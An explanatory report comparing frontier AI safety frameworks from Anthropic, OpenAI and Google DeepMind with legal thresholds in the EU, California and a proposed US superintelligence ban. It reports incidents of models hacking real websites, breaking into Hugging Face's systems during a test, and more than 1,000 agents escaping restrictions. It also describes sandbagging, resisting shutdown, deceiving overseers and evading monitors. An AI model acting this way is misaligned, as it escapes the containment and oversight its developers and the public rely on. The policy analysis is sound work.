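Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* claims that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the harm from known misalignment is low, and that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, the report considers safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. These claims pointed to a very low risk, but Anthropic rated it "low" because it had become less certain of them.

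Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating but doubts some of the claims behind it. The formula is true by definition, so the conclusion depends entirely on the estimates, and one flaw can make several of them wrong. A model skilled enough to hide its aims in tests might also hide them from monitors, so Mowshowitz rejects the claim that safeguards would probably catch pervasive misalignment that testing had missed. In the example above, if P were 10% and U were 100% for such a model, the risk would be 10 units, 20 times the original figure. Anthropic lists some of the same weaknesses, including the possibility that models recognize tests more often than it believes.

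There is also evidence that Anthropic's monitoring can miss things. Mowshowitz reports that models in one evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old records after separate failures at OpenAI. This weakens the argument that staff would have noticed if a model had a hidden plan, though it doesn't show that any model had one.

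Outside review has been limited so far. The policy requires it only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, asks for it. The evaluator METR reviewed the misalignment section, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) calls that work "relatively lightweight". The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

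## OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds for each area of risk

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks rate a model separately in each area of risk, while Anthropic's first policy put the whole model in a single class. With separate ratings, a model can be past a threshold in biology and below every threshold in cybersecurity, and the company doesn't need a rule for combining many results into one level.

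### From four grades to two thresholds

OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the first version, staff graded each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. They did this before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its grades with safeguards were medium or lower, and could develop it further only if they were high or lower. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI had to run tests at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled.

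Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only the top two grades and turned them into thresholds. OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" because they had not affected its practical decisions. As a result, a model that goes from useless to moderately helpful for an attacker gets no new rating.

OpenAI also stopped judging safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the model with them turned on, an approach it now calls flawed. A model might refuse every question on a test and still answer an attacker who rephrases them. OpenAI now rates the capabilities of a version of the model that almost never refuses, and assesses each safeguard separately.

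OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds both concern severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model with High capability significantly increases the danger from existing ways of causing such harm, while one with Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat.

| Area | High | Critical |
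|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
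| AI self-improvement | Greatly assists AI researchers | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI defines a novice as someone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject. "Counterfactual" assistance is help beyond what the novice could get from the tools available in 2021. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

### What OpenAI tracks

OpenAI sets thresholds only in areas where the risk passes five tests:

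1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** Evaluators can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm would meet the definition above.
4. **Net new.** Without frontier AI, nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost, or the attackers in question couldn't cause it at all.
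5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the harm immediately, or would have no feasible way to prevent it once it was under way.

The three areas in the table are OpenAI's "tracked categories". Five more are "research categories", which OpenAI studies but for which it has set no thresholds:

- **Long-range autonomy:** carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction
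- **Sandbagging:** performing differently in tests than in real use, for example by hiding an ability
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation:** surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources while resisting shutdown
- **Undermining safeguards:** deceiving overseers, for example, or planting weaknesses in safety code
- **Nuclear and radiological threats:** helping someone create them undetected

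OpenAI can't yet rigorously measure some of the risks in its research categories. Others would cause harm indirectly, by weakening the protections against tracked risks. OpenAI made nuclear weapons a research category because much of the necessary expertise is secret, so nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. It split the old autonomy category into three parts. It tracks one, self-improvement, and made the other two research categories. It removed persuasion from the framework.

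### What High and Critical require

If a model is rated High, OpenAI must have strong security during development and, before release, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical rating requires such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. In all three areas, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model rated Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be good enough.

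Before OpenAI uses a model rated High in cybersecurity internally on a large scale, it must also protect itself against the model acting against its developers' intentions. A High rating in either of the other two areas doesn't trigger this requirement. A model skilled at hacking might escape its isolated test environment or disable the software that monitors it, and OpenAI relies on that environment and software to contain every other risk.

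To show that its safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI lists the plausible ways the harm could happen and argues against each. For misuse, it can argue that users can't get the model to help, that monitors would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it can argue that the model is unable to act alone, has good values, follows instructions, is under effective oversight, or lacks the access it would need.

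OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

### OpenAI's plan to go beyond the framework

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) that it needed "a broader approach" that extends beyond its current framework, for two reasons. Early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capability, which OpenAI later confirmed. Also, a different, unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test.

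The break-in exposed a weakness in the framework. Most of its safeguards apply when OpenAI releases a model or rates it Critical, and OpenAI had done neither with this one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model. OpenAI's chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

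OpenAI now monitors reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations whenever they involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the training or evaluation unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. It applies above a level of general capability, whereas the framework sets separate thresholds for each area of risk.

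Astra also tested the framework's instruction to halt, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes as a commitment to pause development at the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some frontier training for two weeks while continuing smaller-scale work under stricter controls, then restarted its largest run on August 28. It formally rated Astra Critical on September 1. Whether OpenAI followed the framework exactly depends partly on whether the duty to halt began on September 1 or on August 7, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating.

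OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached it first. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was in progress, and no new version appears to have followed by early December. Two later OpenAI publications give some signs of its direction. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and said it was working on a framework for this. Such a rule would apply whatever the model's ratings. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, groups safeguards by stage: research, internal use and release.

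### Google's Critical and Tracked Capability Levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 on April 17, applies to Google DeepMind's models. It covers three kinds of misuse: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Another area combines AI research with misalignment.

A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is the point at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets each CCL by working out the main ways a model could lead to such harm, then identifying the minimum capabilities the model would need. Each CCL has a recommended level of security against theft or tampering, based on the RAND scale that Anthropic also cites.

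| CCL | What reaches it | Security level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | 2+ | Defenses are hard to build, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal the model |
| Cyber | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at that scale | 2+ | States might want the model, but defenders could automate their work and society could adapt |
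| Harmful manipulation | Substantially and systematically changes beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, with harm at that scale | 2+ | Harm would develop slowly, and society has other defenses |
| AI research (two CCLs) | Substantially accelerates AI progress, or fully automates research teams | 3 and 4 | A thief could use the model to build much more powerful ones |

Level 2+ is Google's own addition to the RAND scale. It adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's level 2. The extra measures may include background checks, a team dedicated to insider threats, and exercises that simulate sophisticated hackers. Anthropic, by contrast, excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard in 2025.

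Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) because some models might pose "significant" risks before they could cause severe harm. The CBRN TCL, for instance, covers models that create a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe consequences. Without it, a model could help with smaller attacks and still be below every CBRN threshold. Google doesn't define "significant" or "severe" by a number of deaths or a sum of money.

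The other TCL concerns misalignment. A model reaches it when it is good enough at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then assesses the risk periodically, including the risk from important internal uses such as building security systems. It may accept the risk because its defenses are good, or because the model is very unlikely to tend to undermine human control.

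| | TCL | CCL |
|---|---|---|
| Harm at stake | Significant but not severe | Severe |
| Areas | CBRN, misalignment | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research |
| Recommended security level | None | 2+, 3 or 4 |
| Required before public release | An assessment that the remaining risk is acceptable | The same assessment, supported by a safety case |

A safety case is a structured argument, open to assessment, that the developer has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the CCLs, to warn it that a model might reach a CCL before the next full assessment. These differ from TCLs, which mark a smaller danger that already exists.

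Google has no equivalent of OpenAI's halt. When a model reaches a misuse CCL, Google requires adequate security, but it can keep developing the model and using it internally without the other safeguards, which it requires only before external release.

### One moderately helpful model under both frameworks

Suppose a model helps ransomware gangs, which lock companies' files and demand payment. It explains published software flaws, adapts known attack code and writes convincing emails, so a gang that used to attack ten companies a month now attacks fifteen. The model rarely finds new flaws, and it can't break into a well-defended network alone.

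OpenAI would assess the model as follows:

1. Testers run automated hacking tests on a version that almost never refuses, using the strongest settings and the best supporting software. They treat the result as a minimum, because attackers may later find ways to get more out of the model.
2. They compare the scores with marks set in advance and send a report to the Safety Advisory Group.
3. The group decides whether the model has reached High. It doesn't automate whole attacks or find useful new flaws, which suggests that it hasn't. But the definition introduces automated attacks with the word "including", and a 50% increase in attacks might show that the model has removed some other bottleneck. The group can ask for deeper tests, such as trials by expert hackers.

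Google would take a similar route:

1. Before the first public release, testers run "early warning evaluations", giving the model suitable tools and computing power.
2. They compare the results with the alert threshold for the cyber CCL. Google has no TCL for cyber, so no lower threshold applies.
3. If the model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL and prepares a response. This usually means new safeguards, but if the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, Google may simply move the alert threshold.

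| Finding | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly below the threshold | May take no further action under the Preparedness Framework | Considers the risk acceptable for development and release |
| Likely to reach it | Starts work on safeguards before a formal rating | Prepares a response once the model reaches the alert threshold |
| At the threshold (High or the cyber CCL) | High-standard security, misuse safeguards before release, and misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use | Security level 2+ or other security it considers adequate, plus misuse safeguards and a safety case before public release |

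On the most natural reading, this model falls below both thresholds, so neither framework would require special safeguards. OpenAI would still have to record the risk under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 that explains how the company meets new laws. That framework has three cyber tiers, and Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical. Tier 1 includes models that give "material technical assistance" to attacks using known methods, which describes this model well. Tier 1 requires OpenAI to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, but doesn't prescribe any particular safeguard.

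A cautious company might rate the model higher. OpenAI has sometimes treated models as past a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they were. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025), OpenAI announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Its models' success rate in hacking exercises had risen from 27% to 76% in three months.

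Google's answer also depends on whether it counts the harm from separate attacks together. Suppose 1,000 gangs use the model, each makes five extra attacks a month, and each attack costs its victim $2 million. The extra damage is 1,000 × 5 × 12 × $2 million, or $120 billion a year. That total might well qualify as severe, but the cyber CCL refers to "high impact" attacks, and none of these attacks is close to high impact on its own.

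The answer would be different in biology. If the model gave a would-be poisoner a similar amount of help, Google might place it at the CBRN TCL and would then have to assess and reduce the risk before release. The Preparedness Framework has no rating below High that OpenAI could give the model.

### How much the wording leaves to judgment

Terms such as "meaningful", "reasonably hardened" and "acceptable" leave the companies a lot of discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, says version 2 is more sensibly structured than the previous version but "underspecified". Its main complaint is that OpenAI generally doesn't specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

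In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented the new version as strengthening what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The framework requires each safeguard to meet a standard, but OpenAI chooses both the standard and how to measure the safeguard against it. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get past its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and OpenAI has other defenses behind the refusals, but the framework gives outsiders no way to tell whether 91.5% meets OpenAI's standard.

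Both companies defend their use of judgment. OpenAI says its lists of safeguards are illustrative because many of the techniques still need research. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science is young, and it wants mitigations to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". A precise rule could be worse if it measured the wrong thing. For example, a developer might pass a fixed hacking test while its model found an easier way to do damage. But the people making these judgments work for a company that wants to release the model, and a vague standard makes it harder for anyone else to prove them wrong.

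### When a rival releases a risky model

Either company may relax its safeguards if a competitor has already released a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI's reason is that such a release raises the danger in the world and limits how much its own safeguards can reduce it. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, blocking them on OpenAI's service achieves less. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the situation exists, and it then sets three conditions:

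- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's, and it shares information to support that claim.

Google's version is looser. When Google assesses the remaining risk of misuse, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It may also accept lower security if that matches or exceeds the security of similar models elsewhere, or if it thinks the benefits of releasing a model's weights openly outweigh the risks. The framework doesn't require Google to announce these adjustments or to remain safer than the competitor. Google argues that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them.

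The argument is strongest when the competitor's model is just as capable and anyone can download it. It is weaker when the competitor could still withdraw its model or fix its safeguards, because attackers could then switch to the second poorly protected model. Companies could also enter a slow race to the bottom. Under OpenAI's third condition, a company that follows a careless competitor must stay slightly safer, but it could still give up most of its own protection. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether that condition is met.

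OpenAI measures how much a model helps with biological weapons compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures how much a model helps with misuse compared with a world without generative AI. A competitor's release therefore can't lower a model's rating on those measures, but it can reduce the safeguards that the rating requires.

### Risks that are hard to measure

OpenAI's five tests could leave out a serious danger because nobody has worked out how to test for it. Requiring measurability is reasonable, since a company's promise to act at a threshold means little if it can't detect when a model reaches it. But this justifies not setting a threshold more than it justifies paying less attention to the risk. OpenAI's research categories partly address this by committing it to study dangers it doesn't yet track. They also include suggested responses to problems such as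 possible sandbagging, where OpenAI should find a way around the behavior or assume a cautiously high estimate of what the model can do.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework entirely, saying that it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. The company handles persuasion through other measures, including investigating influence operations and banning the use of its products for political campaigning.

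Mowshowitz rejects this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The 2023 framework reserved its critical grade for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, and Mowshowitz doubts that society could cope with such a model even if warned. Mowshowitz argues that a preparedness framework should track risks "long before they become problems". This is a strong objection to dropping the category entirely, because OpenAI could have kept studying persuasion without claiming that any current model was dangerous.

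Gradual persuasion also fits poorly with OpenAI's fifth test, which favors sudden or irreversible harm. Google accepts that manipulation would do its damage slowly, but treats this as a reason for moderate security rather than for leaving manipulation out. It calls its manipulation CCL exploratory and expects it may change substantially. OpenAI has since listed harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, also as an exploratory risk area, but without defining tiers for it. The company thinks monitoring how people use a released model may work better against influence operations than testing the model beforehand.

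## Legal tiers based on computing power, revenue and listed traits

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework because California and the European Union (EU) now require some AI developers to explain how they manage severe risks. Lawmakers have mostly identified these developers by the computing power used to train a model and by annual revenue, both of which a company can find in its own records. The companies' own capability levels would work poorly for this purpose because each company defines its levels differently, applies them itself, and often can't do so until it has built and tested the model.

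### Computing power and revenue

The EU's AI Act has a tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters this tier if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes this as an initial threshold to capture the most advanced models. Both routes into the tier were still in the law on July 27, 2026, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

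California's SB 53 makes computing power part of the definition of a "frontier model", whereas the EU treats it only as evidence of capability. SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, which Mayer Brown (2025) describes as one that is trained on broad data, has a wide range of uses and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the European figure. Most of the duties fall only on "large" developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also has a $500 million revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

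One advantage of computing power is that a developer can predict it. Pinsent Masons notes that under the AI Act, developers are expected to know, before they finish a model, that it will cross the line, because training takes so much planning. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they complete 4 × 10¹⁸ a second, so they reach 10²⁵ operations after about 29 days and 10²⁶ after about 290. A company that books the chips for a year of training knows from the start that it will cross both lines.

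Revenue indicates what a company can afford, not how dangerous its models are. In July 2025, a California State Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid overburdening startups. By September, legislators had raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns (California State Assembly, 2025). They had also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Under the revenue test, a startup with $10 billion from investors but only $50 million in sales would escape most of the law, even if it had trained the world's most capable model.

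Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. If a new method lets developers reach the same ability with a tenth of the computing power, a model that once needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations will need only 2 × 10²⁵, and will fall outside California's frontier tier without being any safer. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes a yearly review by the state's Department of Technology, but the department can only recommend changes to the Legislature. An earlier draft of the law would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

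### A small dangerous model and a large harmless one

A common rule of thumb for the computing power needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Consider three invented models:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Over 10²⁵ (EU)? | Over 10²⁶ (California)? |
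|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Student | 30 billion | 5 trillion | 9 × 10²³ | No | No |
| Large but harmless | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The student learns from text the teacher generated. Suppose it becomes nearly as good as the teacher at finding flaws in software. Its training took less than 1% as much computing power, so it is far below both lines, but an attacker would find it almost as useful and much cheaper to run.

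The student's total depends on whether generating its training text counts as training. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so if the teacher generated all 5 trillion tokens, it used about 2 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹² = 10²⁵ operations. Including these brings the student's total to 1.09 × 10²⁵, just over the European threshold. If the teacher generated only a tenth of the text, including its operations brings the total to 1.9 × 10²⁴, which is still below the threshold.

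Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that a smaller variant of a larger general-purpose AI model also counts as general-purpose AI under the EU AI Act. But this is the Act's basic category, and not every model in it is in the systemic-risk tier. California's SB 53 includes the computing power used for fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, in its total, according to PolicyRisk. A developer therefore can't restart the count at zero by fine-tuning the teacher, but apparently can by training a new student model on the teacher's text. The European Commission could still designate the student as a systemic-risk model because of its capabilities if someone noticed them, whereas SB 53 excludes models below its computing threshold.

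The third model in the table is a general assistant whose developer removed advanced science and computer code from the training text. It writes good letters and stories in 100 languages but can't help anyone build a weapon or attack a network. In the EU, its developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk with evidence about the model's capabilities. That may be difficult, because a model's failure on a test doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. In California, whether the model is harmless doesn't affect whether it counts as a frontier model.

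The mistake about the student model is more serious because its developer may release a dangerous model without telling anyone how it manages the risk, while the harmless model's developer only has to do some unnecessary paperwork. Computing power is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding who must test and report, but a poor one for deciding which models are safe.

### How the laws rely on companies' levels

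The law largely lets a developer that meets its criteria for large developers decide what counts as dangerous. According to the California Legislature, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that explains how it will address catastrophic harms. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes this reliance on disclosure as a retreat by the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, after the governor vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024. The July 2025 amendments would have required developers to state their capability thresholds, disclose when a model exceeded one, and document their response.

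The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks them to define tiers of systemic risk. In both places, a legislature or regulator sets the numerical threshold that determines which companies are covered, and each covered company writes the levels that determine what it must do.

The words "comply with" let California's Attorney General hold a company to promises that used to be voluntary, which also gives the company a reason to promise less. OpenAI's legal framework says, for example, that the company "may" seek advice from outside experts. Its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, is a separate document that OpenAI (2026) describes as including practices beyond current legal requirements. Keeping those practices out of the legal document may make them easier to change.

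### OpenAI's legal and voluntary lists

On one subject, however, OpenAI's legal framework is broader than its voluntary one.

| Risk | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds | Three tiers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Studied, with no threshold | Covered, but the upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats |
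| AI self-improvement | Two thresholds | Part of loss of control |
| Evading human control | Studied, with no threshold | Part of loss of control, which has three tiers |
| Harmful manipulation | Removed in 2025 | Covered, with no tiers |

OpenAI's legal duties require it to cover manipulation again, but this has made little practical difference so far. Because manipulation has no tiers, no test result can show that a model has become too manipulative to release.

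The legal framework also counts smaller disasters. Its definition of systemic risk includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would meet the first definition but not the second. California's definition is slightly wider, because it counts serious injuries as well as deaths toward the 50, according to the National Law Review. An attack that killed 20 people and badly injured 200 would therefore qualify in California but fall short of the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in OpenAI's framework.

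The tiers for loss of control are new, and OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. Each one combines two abilities:

| Tier | Skill at complex work | Skill at evading oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable at tasks with many steps, but not close to an expert | Deceives people only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to |
| 2 | Broadly equal to an expert | Reliably evades several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
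| 3 | Better than the best experts at most complex projects, and able to work alone for long periods | Monitors can't reliably detect evasion or rule it out |

These tiers work well only if the two abilities grow together. A model that outperformed every expert but was very bad at hiding its actions would be too skilled for Tier 1 but too easy to catch for Tier 2. The last cell also partly describes the monitors, so a model could drop out of Tier 3 without changing if OpenAI built better ones.

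### A bill that would ban listed traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. The bill would use computing power only for a temporary pause and would base its permanent ban on what a system can do. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill would pause work on systems whose training takes 10²⁵ operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules.

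The bill defines superintelligence in two ways: as a system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or as one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first definition has the familiar problem of not specifying how many tasks count as "most". It is still narrower than the version Sanders and Casar summarized earlier that month in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which included systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks.

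The ban also covers "precursor" traits, meaning any that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six and would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions.

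Reason mainly objects that this would outlaw models already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. People might disagree about whether a model "greatly" accelerates research, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

The criticism looks right, and deception illustrates it even more clearly than research does. OpenAI's lowest tier for loss of control already describes a model that deceives people when a test strongly prompts it to. The sponsors' list resembles the companies' thresholds but leaves out their qualifying words. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help with a weapon, while the list sets no minimum, so a model that helped slightly might count. Reason adds that the criminal penalties, up to 20 years in prison, apply to reckless as well as intentional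 violations.

The sponsors may not regard this as a flaw. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Bernie Sanders' Senate office, Casar called existing models "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled". The release cites a July incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents reached the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out. It also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. That is too strong, since OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks in August, though it decided for itself when to restart. Casar told reporters that relying on promises based on a company's own tolerance for risk is "not how this works in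 any other industry".

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes two supporters of the bill from inside the industry, a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, but he objects in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

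Trait-based bans are harder to comply with than computing thresholds. A developer can count operations in advance, but it may discover that a model can deceive people or design a weapon only by building and testing it, and by then it has already developed a banned system. A narrower definition would catch fewer developers this way. A British private member's bill, which Pinsent Masons considers very unlikely to become law, would restrict systems that could seriously damage national security by subverting or sidelining the authorities. Few existing models would fit that description, compared with the great many that can deceive someone.

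In November, Casar also called for a narrower American bill, a "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, but Reason found that the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

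## Three companies' thresholds for automated AI research

The September bill does not define recursive self-improvement, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each tried to define the point at which AI greatly speeds up its own development. OpenAI worries that new capabilities and dangers could then appear faster than its current oversight could find them. In principle, the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also covers research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, where fast progress could upset the balance of power between countries. For now, Anthropic tests only for automated AI research, partly because it is easier to assess and partly because faster AI progress could soon lead to the other dangers.

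### The definitions

| Threshold | What meets it | Unit rated | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Impact equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | A model, through its effect on OpenAI's staff | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI: Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a model that brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time, for several months | A model | The pace of progress in 2024 |
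| Anthropic | Models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation | Anthropic's models together, or AI progress as a whole | Its research staff, or the pace without significant help from AI |
| Google: acceleration | A model whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress | A model in use | Historical rates |
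| Google: automation | A model that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | A model | Google's research teams |

A model that is weak at one essential research skill can still meet a threshold for helping researchers, but not one for replacing them. Suppose a model can do 95% of a team's work but can't judge which experiments are worth running. It might be an excellent assistant to every researcher, which is what OpenAI's High threshold describes, but the company would still need its researchers.

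The cost limits differ too. If a company's researchers cost $1 billion a year and AI could replace them for $3 billion, the AI would satisfy Anthropic's limit but probably not Google's. If the price later fell, the same model could cross Google's threshold without any change in its abilities. Google's phrase "any team" is ambiguous. It most naturally means every team, but if one team is enough, a model that replaced a small group that does routine work would qualify.

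Replacing researchers may not speed up research very much. Suppose researchers work for ten weeks of a 20-week project and spend the other ten waiting for training runs to finish. AI that did their work instantly would cut the project to ten weeks, doubling the pace. OpenAI's example for Critical is the improvement from its model o1 to its model o3 in four weeks, a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024. To reach that speed, the AI would also have to cut the waiting time from ten weeks to four, perhaps by choosing better experiments. Full automation could therefore meet both parts of Anthropic's definition but not OpenAI's speed criterion, though a good enough AI researcher might meet OpenAI's other criterion.

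OpenAI calls the superhuman agent a leading indicator and the faster pace a lagging one. A company might need three months at five times the 2024 pace to confirm that the acceleration was lasting, and by then it would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. Google's acceleration threshold has a similar delay because the model must already have sped up progress. Anthropic can act sooner because its threshold covers a doubling that it either observes or expects, but an expectation is harder for outsiders to check.

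The companies can also use evidence about themselves. When Google tests for misuse, it has to allow for attackers who work harder than its testers to draw out a model's abilities. But it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does. It may therefore use its own rate of progress to judge whether a model is near these two thresholds.

### What doubling the pace means

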